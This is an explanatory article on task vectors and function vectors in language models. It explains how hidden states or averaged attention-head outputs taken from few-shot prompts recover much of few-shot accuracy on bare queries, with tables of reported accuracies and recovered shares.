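# Function vectors and task vectors: how much few-shot accuracy they recover without examples

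## Zero-shot accuracy, few-shot accuracy and the gap between them

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It often fails a task when the prompt contains only a question but succeeds when a few worked examples come first. Task vectors and function vectors are lists of numbers that researchers record inside the model while it processes worked examples, then insert into the same model while it processes a question alone. With the vector inserted, the model often answers correctly without any examples in the prompt.

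*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea independently. A vector of a few thousand numbers probably can't hold the vocabulary of French or the capitals of the world. If inserting one is enough to get correct translations and capitals, perhaps the model could already do the task and lacked only a cue. To judge that inference, we need to be clear about what a model's accuracy with and without examples measures.

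### One task, three prompts

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of naming a country's capital to illustrate the ways of prompting a model. The table shows this task for the query "Egypt", with the arrow that Hendel and colleagues use to mark where the answer goes.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
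|---|---|
| Bare query | Egypt → |
| Instructed query | Map a country to its capital city: Egypt → |
| Few-shot prompt | Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Egypt → |

After each of these prompts, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The answer counts as correct if the most probable token is "Cairo". Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with single-token answers, which keeps the scoring simple. Accuracy is the fraction of queries that the model answers correctly.

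Each pair such as "Japan → Tokyo" is a demonstration. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The term goes back to OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and its predecessor. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises patterns from training. Others use the term less carefully, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often use it for cases where the model appears to learn a new task from the prompt.

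Researchers apply "zero-shot" to different kinds of prompts. Brown and colleagues use it for a prompt that contains an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", but no demonstrations. In work on task vectors and function vectors, the zero-shot prompt is usually just the query, which does not state the task.

A low score on a bare query is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task. A person who saw only "Egypt →" might just as reasonably reply "Africa" or "Arabic". Hendel and colleagues tested LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, on two tasks that use the same kind of input, a list of letters such as "a,b,c →". The correct answer is the first letter in one task and the last letter in the other. On bare queries, the model scores 0.96 on the first-letter task and 0.02 on the last-letter task, because it gives the first letter by default in both. With demonstrations, it scores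 1.00 and 0.96.

The gap can be far smaller when the prompt makes the task clear. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions without demonstrations and 71.2% with them, a gain of about 7 points. LLaMA 13B's accuracy at naming capitals rose from 17% on bare queries to 86% with demonstrations, a gain of 69 points. The models and tests differ, so this comparison does not measure the effect of an instruction, but it is a reason to check what kind of zero-shot prompt researchers used when they report a large gap.

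### What demonstrations can supply

Demonstrations can show which task the user has in mind, such as naming a country's capital rather than its continent. They can show what form the answer should take, in this case a single name without "The capital of Egypt is" before it. They can also supply the mapping from inputs to outputs. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides their role more finely, into four aspects: the pairing of inputs with labels, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of possible labels, and the layout.

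A model can fail zero-shot simply because the prompt doesn't make clear what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases for this reason. For example, if someone asks for a table of world records without saying which columns to include, even a human might get it wrong. When Davidson and colleagues compared demonstrations with instructions, they left out a few classification datasets because a short instruction, unlike demonstrations, may not convey the expected answer format.

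Whether the mapping comes from the demonstrations depends on the task. No demonstration in the table above mentions Cairo, so if the model answers "Cairo", the link between Egypt and Cairo came from its weights. The demonstrations can only have indicated that the answer should be a capital. Now suppose the demonstrations are film reviews, each followed by a 3 or a 7, and the prompt's writer tossed a coin to decide which digit means a good review. The model cannot have learned that code in training, so it can learn it only from the pairs in the prompt.

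Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw the corresponding distinction. Task recognition is the use of demonstrations to identify a task that the model can already do. Task learning is the use of demonstrations to acquire an input-output mapping that the model did not have. They also give a formal condition for pure recognition. Write x for the query, y for the answer, and x_i and y_i for the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations. Then:

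p(y | x, the pairs (x_i, y_i)) = p(y | x, the set of x_i, the set of y_i)

The model's prediction depends on which inputs and outputs appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. For example, film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" look like sentiment classification even when half the labels are wrong. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered the performance of nearly all their models by no more than 5 points on classification and multiple-choice tasks, although Pan and colleagues later found a bigger drop in larger models.

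Researchers still use the distinction. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But the boundary between them is less sharp than the definitions imply. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a new code may be relating the pattern to concepts it acquired in pre-training, which would be an elaborate kind of recognition.

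Latent competence is an ability stored in the weights that a given prompt does not bring out. The same ability may be latent under a bare query but visible when the prompt includes an instruction. Task recognition requires latent competence, because the model can only recognise a task it can already do. Task learning does not require the model to know the particular mapping already, but the model still needs a general ability to infer a rule from input-output pairs.

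### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights that both of the 2023 papers tested, consists of 28 layers. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and every layer then updates that vector. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum, in which each layer takes the current state as its input and adds its own output to the total. For the last position in the prompt, Todd and colleagues write this as:

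h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + (a_l1 + a_l2 + … + a_lJ)

Here h_l and h_(l−1) are the hidden states after layer l and the layer before it. m_l is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each term in the brackets is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads, where J is 16 in GPT-J. A head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the current hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

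Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. In the few-shot prompt above, the model makes its prediction from the hidden state at the last arrow. "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris" can affect that state only through attention heads, at one layer or several, either directly or through a position in between, such as "Egypt". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads most involved in task recognition put more weight on the labels in the demonstrations, while those most involved in task learning put more on the query.

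An experimenter can insert a vector v into a model by replacing or adding. Replacing substitutes v for the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, while adding changes h to h + v. For example, if hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.5, 3), replacing would give (0.5, 3) and adding would give (2.5, 4). Neither method changes the model's weights.

Hendel and colleagues take a whole hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations, which they call a task vector, and use it to replace the corresponding state in a bare query. This erases anything that the arrow position had gathered about "Egypt", but the remaining layers can still get it from the position of "Egypt" itself, which is left unchanged. Todd and colleagues instead add a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of a few selected attention heads, to the hidden state, so its existing contents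 remain available to the later layers.

"Task vector" also has an older, different meaning. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a model on a task (train it further on examples of that task) and subtract the original weights from the new ones to get a task vector. This vector has one entry for every weight, so billions for a model the size of GPT-J, and adding it to the original model changes the weights for every later prompt. Subtracting it can remove a behaviour. For example, subtracting a vector from fine-tuning on toxic comments cut a GPT-2 model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

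Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed the term "task vector". Its older sense, a vector made by fine-tuning, is still current, for example in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), so a paper's title may not show which kind of vector it is about. Confusing the two would undermine any argument about latent competence, because fine-tuning can put a new ability into the weights, and success with a vector made that way doesn't show that the original model had the ability.

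### The recovered share

Accuracy with a vector is a poor measure of what the vector contributes, since a model may score well with no help at all. The recovered share takes the zero-shot score into account:

recovered share = (accuracy with the vector − zero-shot accuracy) / (few-shot accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

A share of 0 means that the vector doesn't improve on zero-shot accuracy, and a share of 1 means that it improves accuracy as much as the demonstrations do. Hendel and colleagues report the three accuracies for each of their tasks and models, and the shares in the last column are calculated from them.

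| Model and task | Bare query | With task vector | Few-shot | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-J, last item of a list | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| LLaMA 7B, first item of a list | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

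On the capitals task, demonstrations raise LLaMA 13B's accuracy by 0.69 and the vector raises it by 0.67, so the vector recovers nearly all of the gain. On the task of giving the last item of a list, demonstrations raise GPT-J's accuracy by 0.76 and the vector raises it by 0.40, about half as much. Dividing the vector's accuracy by the few-shot accuracy would give a higher figure for this task, 0.64, because it also counts answers that the model already got right without the vector.

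The next-letter task has a share above 1 because GPT-J named the next letter more reliably with the vector than with the demonstrations. This is possible because few-shot accuracy is a point of comparison, not an upper limit. The result is probably not specific to GPT-J, since accuracy on this task is also higher with the vector than with the demonstrations in all three LLaMA models and in Pythia 12B, another open model.

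When the gap is very small, the share recovered is mostly noise, and it is better to look at the three accuracies. In the two rows on the first item of a list, both models score 0.98 with the vector and 1.00 with demonstrations, but the share is 0.50 for LLaMA 30B and 0.85 for the other model, only because their bare-query scores differ. LLaMA 30B's gap is just 0.04, so a one-point change in its accuracy with the vector would move the share to 0.75 or 0.25.

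The choice of zero-shot prompt affects both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that an instruction alone brought LLaMA 13B to 0.80 accuracy on capitals. The same vector would then recover 0.04 of a 0.06 gap, a share of 0.67, compared with 0.97 when the zero-shot prompt is the bare query.

The share recovered also depends on the test questions. Todd and colleagues score their function vectors only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy in their main results is 100% by construction. Across six tasks, the function vector raises GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% on bare queries to 57.5%, which is 52.0 of the 94.5 points in the gap, or a share of 0.55. They report similar results when they include the other queries. But the share cannot exceed 1 on the filtered set, so a case like the next-letter task, where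 the vector did better than the demonstrations, could not appear.

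## Task vectors: replacing one hidden state

When a model processes a few-shot prompt, its attention heads can draw on both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. It might answer "Egypt →" by comparing Egypt with each country in the demonstrations, or by a mixture of steps with no simple description. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues proposed a simpler account, in which the model first condenses the demonstrations into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query. Later researchers still use Hendel and colleagues' procedure for testing this account, with small changes.

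### A learning step and an application step

Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the model. The hypothesis is:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The learning step A turns the demonstrations S into a vector, θ = A(S), without using the query. The application step f computes the answer from the query and θ, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only through θ.

Hendel and colleagues borrow this picture from statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm picks one function from a fixed set, the hypothesis class. For a linear classifier, every function in the class has the form h(x; θ) = θ · x, and training finds a good θ. After training, the classifier uses θ and no longer needs the training examples. Under the hypothesis, a language model works similarly. Its weights stay fixed, each value of θ gives a different function of the query, and the demonstrations select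 one of these functions.

The hypothesis could have been false, because not every method of learning from examples splits in two like this. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training examples and compares each new query with them. If a language model did the same with its demonstrations, a vector computed without the query would be a poor substitute for them.

The hypothesis is compatible with both task recognition and task learning. A(S) could identify a task the model learned in training, or it could describe a mapping inferred from the pairs.

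### The procedure, from French to English

An ordinary few-shot run doesn't separate the two steps, so Hendel and colleagues use two runs. The example below translates "bonjour" with LLaMA 13B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. The demonstrations and the choice of layer 15 are only illustrative.

1. The experimenter writes a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, an input that has nothing to do with the test question: "chien → dog, rouge → red, maison → house, pomme →".
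2. The model processes this prompt. The experimenter records the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L, here layer 15. These 5,120 numbers are the task vector θ.
3. The model starts again on a prompt that contains only the real query, "bonjour →". After layer 15, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at the arrow with θ and leaves the position of "bonjour" alone.
4. Layers 16 to 40 run as usual. At the arrow, their attention heads can still get information from the position of "bonjour", but there are no demonstrations left to draw on. The correct answer is "hello".

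The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. If the first prompt ended with "bonjour →" instead of "pomme →", the hidden state at the arrow might already contain "hello", or something close to it, by layer 15. Inserting that state into the second run could then produce the right answer by copying it, and the experiment would not show whether the vector represents the task. With "pomme", the only answer that could leak through is "apple", which would be wrong. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a task vector, which must come from a prompt that does not include the test query.

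Hendel and colleagues also tried the more direct solution of keeping the real query in the first prompt but blocking attention to it. This performed poorly. They don't explain why, but a model that has always been able to attend to the input before an arrow may not behave normally when it can't.

The vector can still contain information about the single dummy query used to produce it. To reduce this problem, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, average over many queries. For each task, they run Llama-3 8B on 100 prompts, each with 60 demonstrations and a different query, and take the mean of the hidden states at the final answer marker. This should mostly cancel out the information specific to any one query.

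A useful task vector has to come from an intermediate layer L, late enough for the arrow position to contain information about the task but early enough for the remaining layers to apply it to a new word. Before the first layer, the vector at the arrow represents only the arrow itself, so overwriting it with the same arrow from another prompt changes nothing and the model performs as it does on a bare query. After the last layer, the hidden state already determines the next token, so the model would give its answer to the dummy query, "apple", whatever the real query was.

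Hendel and colleagues find the best layer by trying different values of L on a development set, a group of queries used for choosing settings. Choosing L on the test queries would have made the reported accuracy too high, since the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck. In all their models, accuracy peaks at a similar intermediate layer, even though the number of layers ranges from 28 to 60. But the best layer can differ between tasks. In Llama-3 8B, Xiong and colleagues found it was layer 14 for a set of copying and addition tasks and layer 19 for translating numbers into German, French or Italian.

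### Average accuracy on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 tasks with single-token answers, using seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Six tasks are algorithmic, such as converting a letter to upper case. Four are linguistic, such as turning "go" into "going", and four test factual knowledge, such as naming a person's native language. The other four are translation tasks between English and either French or Spanish, for which the researchers translated the most frequent words in each language with a software package.

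They summarise the result as the vector keeping around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the bare query reaches only 10–20%. The table gives each model's average accuracy, calculated from the accuracies they report for individual tasks.

| Model | Bare query | With task vector | Few-shot | Vector / few-shot | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
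| LLaMA 13B | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The 80–90% figure is the accuracy with the vector divided by the accuracy with demonstrations, not the recovered share. The recovered share is lower than this ratio whenever the vector does worse than the demonstrations, unless bare-query accuracy is zero. On these averages the difference is only one to three points because the bare-query scores are low.

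On a single task, the ratio of accuracy with the vector to accuracy with demonstrations can overstate how much of the demonstrations' benefit the vector recovers. For French to English, Hendel and colleagues report that LLaMA 13B scores 0.25 on bare queries, 0.54 with the vector and 0.72 with demonstrations. The ratio is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75, but the vector recovers (0.54 − 0.25)/(0.72 − 0.25) = 0.62 of the improvement over bare queries. Results on the other tasks also vary widely around the average.

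Even with these qualifications, the averages are good evidence for the hypothesis. The vector is computed without the real query, and the second run contains no demonstrations, yet every model keeps most of the benefit of the demonstrations. As with Egypt and Cairo, the link between "bonjour" and "hello" must come from the weights, because neither word is in the prompt that produced the vector.

It's less clear why the remaining 10–20% isn't recovered. In an ordinary few-shot run, the later layers might also draw directly on the demonstrations, which the procedure removes. The dummy query might also contaminate the vector, or the state at one layer might not capture the whole task. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

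### Conflicting demonstrations

The main experiment shows that a vector can replace the demonstrations, but not that the model relies on such a vector when the demonstrations are present. Perhaps the later layers normally attend to the demonstrations, and use the information at the arrow only when the demonstrations are missing.

To check this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted a vector for another at the final arrow. The two tasks take the same inputs but require different outputs. For example, the prompt might contain pairs like "go → went", followed by the query "eat →", while the vector comes from pairs like "go → going". The model should answer "ate" if its later layers mainly use the demonstrations, and "eating" if they mainly use the vector.

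| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A without the vector | Accuracy on B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund ("going") | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model usually performs the task in the vector (task B), even though every later layer still has access to the demonstrations of the other task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the demonstrations. They suggest that the conflicting demonstrations may partly explain why accuracy on task B isn't higher.

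The list pair is the least convincing of the three, because five of the seven models already give the first item more than half the time on a bare query. A vector that only disrupted the last-item task, without conveying a new one, might therefore push the model back towards the first item. This can't explain the other two results, because all seven models score 0.00 on bare queries for the upper-case and gerund tasks. Knowing how often the model gave task A's answer after the insertion would help, but Hendel and colleagues report only its accuracy on task B.

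### Vectors from different prompts

If θ represents the task, it shouldn't change much when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues used LLaMA 7B to make 50 vectors for each task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep near neighbours together. The vectors for each task formed a separate cluster, and tasks of the same category, such as translation, tended to be close together.

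t-SNE plots can exaggerate the separation between groups, so it is useful that the researchers also measured distances between the original vectors. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. Differences in the inputs alone can't account for the clusters either. Converting a letter to upper case and naming the next letter both start from a single lower-case letter, but their vectors form separate clusters.

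Xiong and colleagues found a related pattern when they mixed demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt. When two tasks had equal numbers of demonstrations, the vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone. This suggests that a vector's position shifts gradually with the evidence in the prompt.

Clustering is weaker evidence than the insertion experiments. It shows that an observer could tell from a hidden state which task the prompt contains, but not that the state can make a model perform the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that hidden states throughout the context indicated which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, but only the states at certain tokens restored performance when inserted into a zero-shot prompt.

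Hendel and colleagues also tried to read the vectors as words. They applied the model's final step, which converts a hidden state into token probabilities, to the task vector. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the 20 most probable tokens include "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. They take this as a sign that the vector carries meaningful information about the task. But the same list includes "Mason" and "immer", and the result doesn't hold for every model. For GPT-J, the top tokens on this task are words like "other", "name" and "true", with nothing about translation. GPT-J's vector still raises its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.66, compared with 0.76 for demonstrations, so a task vector can work without being readable in this way.

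### What the 2023 experiments left open

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that they don't know whether the same mechanism operates in harder cases such as arithmetic reasoning, where one vector may not be enough. They also acknowledge that they tested only single-token answers and don't explain how the model constructs the vector or how the later layers use it.

Researchers have since made some progress on the mechanism. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) treat the two steps as encoding and decoding, and study how well the quality of a model's task encoding predicts its in-context performance. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration.

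The doubt about harder tasks was justified. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors on newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On their translation task, Qwen3-8B scored 0% without demonstrations, 49% with a task vector and 69% with eight demonstrations. On a task that involved reversing its input, it scored 0% without demonstrations, only 9% with a task vector and 67% with the demonstrations.

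## Function vectors: adding the output of a few attention heads

A task vector is a complete hidden state, so it contains everything the last position has gathered up to that layer, including information about the dummy query. Todd and colleagues wanted to isolate the part that conveys the task. They also started with whole hidden states, averaging the state at the last token over many few-shot prompts and adding the average to the state of a bare query. With this addition at layer 12, GPT-J gave the correct antonym for 24.3% of words. The average state contained something about the task but was a weak substitute for the demonstrations.

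They then looked at individual attention heads, since some of these must bring the information about the task to the last position.

### Measuring the effect of one head

Todd and colleagues choose the heads using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the demonstrations, the effect is a higher probability for the correct answer, and each attention head is a possible intermediate step.

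They first record what each head does when the demonstrations are correct. For each task t, they run the model on 100 prompts that contain ten demonstrations and a query, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Write a_lj(p) for the output of head j in layer l at the last token of prompt p. The head's average output for the task is:

mean_lj(t) = (a_lj(p_1) + a_lj(p_2) + … + a_lj(p_100)) / 100

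Next, they make the demonstrations uninformative by shuffling the outputs. A correct prompt for antonyms might be "hot → cold, big → small, light → dark, tall →", and a shuffled version "hot → small, big → dark, light → cold, tall →". The shuffled pairs have no consistent relationship, so the model is less likely to answer "short". The experimenter then runs the shuffled prompt s again, but replaces the output of a single head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The change in the probability of the right answer y is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

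CIE_lj(s) = P(y | s, with a_lj replaced by mean_lj(t)) − P(y | s)

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "short" from 0.10 to 0.14, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.04. Averaging this effect over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE). For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. Ranking all 448 of the model's heads takes a separate run for each head on each prompt, or about 200,000 runs.

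No single head has a large effect. In GPT-J, the most influential head raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average. In Llama 2 70B, a larger model from Meta, the figure is about 0.037. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that most heads score close to zero and only a few have measurable effects. The top heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations. The same heads tend to rank highly across tasks, so using one set of heads for all tasks is reasonable.

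Using shuffled prompts affects which heads rank highly. A shuffled prompt still shows the layout, the kind of input and the possible outputs, but it pairs inputs with the wrong outputs. A head that conveys only the layout would therefore get a low score, because the shuffled prompt already provides that information.

### Constructing and inserting the vector

The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads:

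v_t = the sum of mean_lj(t) over the heads with the highest AIE

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because adding more barely improved accuracy on most tasks. They used more heads for larger models, roughly in proportion to each model's total, up to 100 for Llama 2 70B. The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task has its own vector.

The experimenter adds v_t to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, at a layer about one third of the way through the model.

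This procedure adds the outputs of heads from several layers at a single layer. Todd and colleagues justify it by noting that every layer adds to the same running sum, and that other researchers could swap adjacent layers with little change in a model's behaviour. This is less convincing for layers that are far apart, and one of the ten heads in GPT-J is in layer 24, while the vector is added at layer 9. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at the head's own layer. The results were about as good overall, better for turning verbs into the past tense and worse for translating English into French, so the simplification doesn't seem to hurt results much in GPT-J.

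Averaging over 100 prompts does not reveal how a single prompt conveys the task, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They find that the model's representation of the task is approximately the sum of small signals, one from each demonstration. The model gives more weight to demonstrations that make the task clear than to ambiguous ones.

### Average accuracy on six tasks

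Todd and colleagues focus on six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. The table gives the average accuracy on bare queries and the recovered share calculated from it.

| Model | Heads used | Layer of insertion | Bare query | With function vector | Recovered share |
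|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 0.82 |

Few-shot accuracy is again 100% by construction, so for Llama 2 70B the vector recovers 75.6 points of the 91.8-point gap. Results also differ widely between tasks, which these averages don't show.

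If an answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues check only the first. When the answer is "Pretoria", for example, the output counts as correct if it starts with the token "Pret", whatever comes next. This probably makes little difference for capitals, but a short first token could belong to several words, so some wrong answers might count as correct.

GPT-J reaches only 9.5% accuracy when the added vector is the average of the whole hidden state, which recovers 0.04 of the gain. Task vectors are also whole hidden states and recovered 0.80 of the gain in GPT-J, but Hendel and colleagues replace the state in the bare query, while Todd and colleagues add to it. Adding one complete state to another gives the model a mixture that it would not normally produce. The choice of layer probably matters too, since the average state did better on antonyms at layer 12. The comparison is good evidence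 that selected heads make a better vector to add, but it is weak evidence about how function vectors compare with task vectors. The two papers also use different tasks and test queries, so the difference between 0.80 for task vectors and 0.55 for function vectors does not settle which method is better.

Function vectors work better in prompts with shuffled demonstrations than on bare queries. In shuffled prompts, adding the vector raises GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%, a share of 0.85, and Llama 2 70B's from 52.3% to 96.5%, a share of 0.93. The method of selecting heads may partly explain the difference. It favours heads that supply what a shuffled prompt lacks, but a bare query also lacks examples of the layout and of possible answers. Some of the missing accuracy on bare queries may therefore be due to information that the heads weren't selected to carry.

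### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Simple arithmetic on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, can capture relations between words. For example, subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Italy" gives a vector close to "Rome". A function vector could in principle be just this kind of offset, moving a word's representation directly to that of the answer.

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that a function vector does more than shift a word's vector by a fixed offset. Suppose that adding an offset v to any word's vector gave its antonym. Then big + v = small and small + v = big. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v must be zero and "big" and "small" must have the same vector. Yet a single function vector can make GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions, so the later layers must be carrying out some further, nonlinear computation when the vector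 is present.

Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers, and their effect falls sharply beyond about two thirds of the way through the model. An offset that moved directly to the answer should still work near the end, so a function vector apparently needs enough later layers to carry out the task.

Arithmetic on function vectors would combine tasks rather than words. To test this, Todd and colleagues use lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and define four tasks. First-Copy gives "Italy", Last-Copy gives "France", First-Capital gives "Rome" and Last-Capital gives "Paris". They extract vectors for the first three and calculate one for the fourth:

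Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This would work if each vector were the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that transforms it. The right-hand side would then be (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which leaves last + capital.

The table compares three ways of doing such combined tasks: ten demonstrations in the prompt, a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and a vector calculated from the other three tasks. These tests include queries the model gets wrong with demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy can be below 100%.

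| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten-shot | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, calculated | Llama 2 70B, ten-shot | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
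| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The most striking result is for capitals in GPT-J, where the calculated vector gets 0.60, almost twice the accuracy with ten demonstrations and four times that of the vector extracted from the combined task. GPT-J can evidently produce many of these capitals and find the last country in the list, but demonstrations that combine the two steps often fail to make it do both. Vectors from the simpler tasks may specify those steps more clearly than anything the model derives from the combined demonstrations.

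The advantage over demonstrations is not consistent. On the same task, Llama 2 13B scores 0.86 with demonstrations, 0.73 with the extracted vector and 0.37 with the calculated one. Translation into French works badly in all three models. In Llama 2 70B, even the extracted vector scores 0.13, compared with 0.84 for demonstrations, so the arithmetic can't be the only problem.

The calculated vector beats ten demonstrations on three of eight tasks in GPT-J and on two in each of the Llama models, one of them by only a point. It matches or beats the extracted vector more often. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because selecting a word and transforming it are separate components of these tasks. The results support this for some pairs of steps, but they don't show that function vectors combine in general.

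### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before researchers found function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning involved induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head increases the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry". This could help a model continue a pattern, but copying alone can't produce "Cairo" from a prompt that never mentions it.

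Function-vector heads and induction heads overlap somewhat. Three of the ten heads in GPT-J's function vectors also behave like induction heads on random repeated sequences. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored induction heads by their attention to the matching token in repeated random sequences, and function-vector heads by the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues introduced. The top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two properties are correlated.

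To find out which heads few-shot accuracy depends on, Yin and Steinhardt replaced each selected head's output with its average across the tasks, which removed any information about the particular prompt. They did this to between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads.

Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the same number of induction heads. The two had similar effects in the smallest model, but the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but much of that reduction came from induction heads that were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed other induction heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion weights fell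 about as much as when they removed random heads. When they instead kept the top induction heads and removed other function-vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

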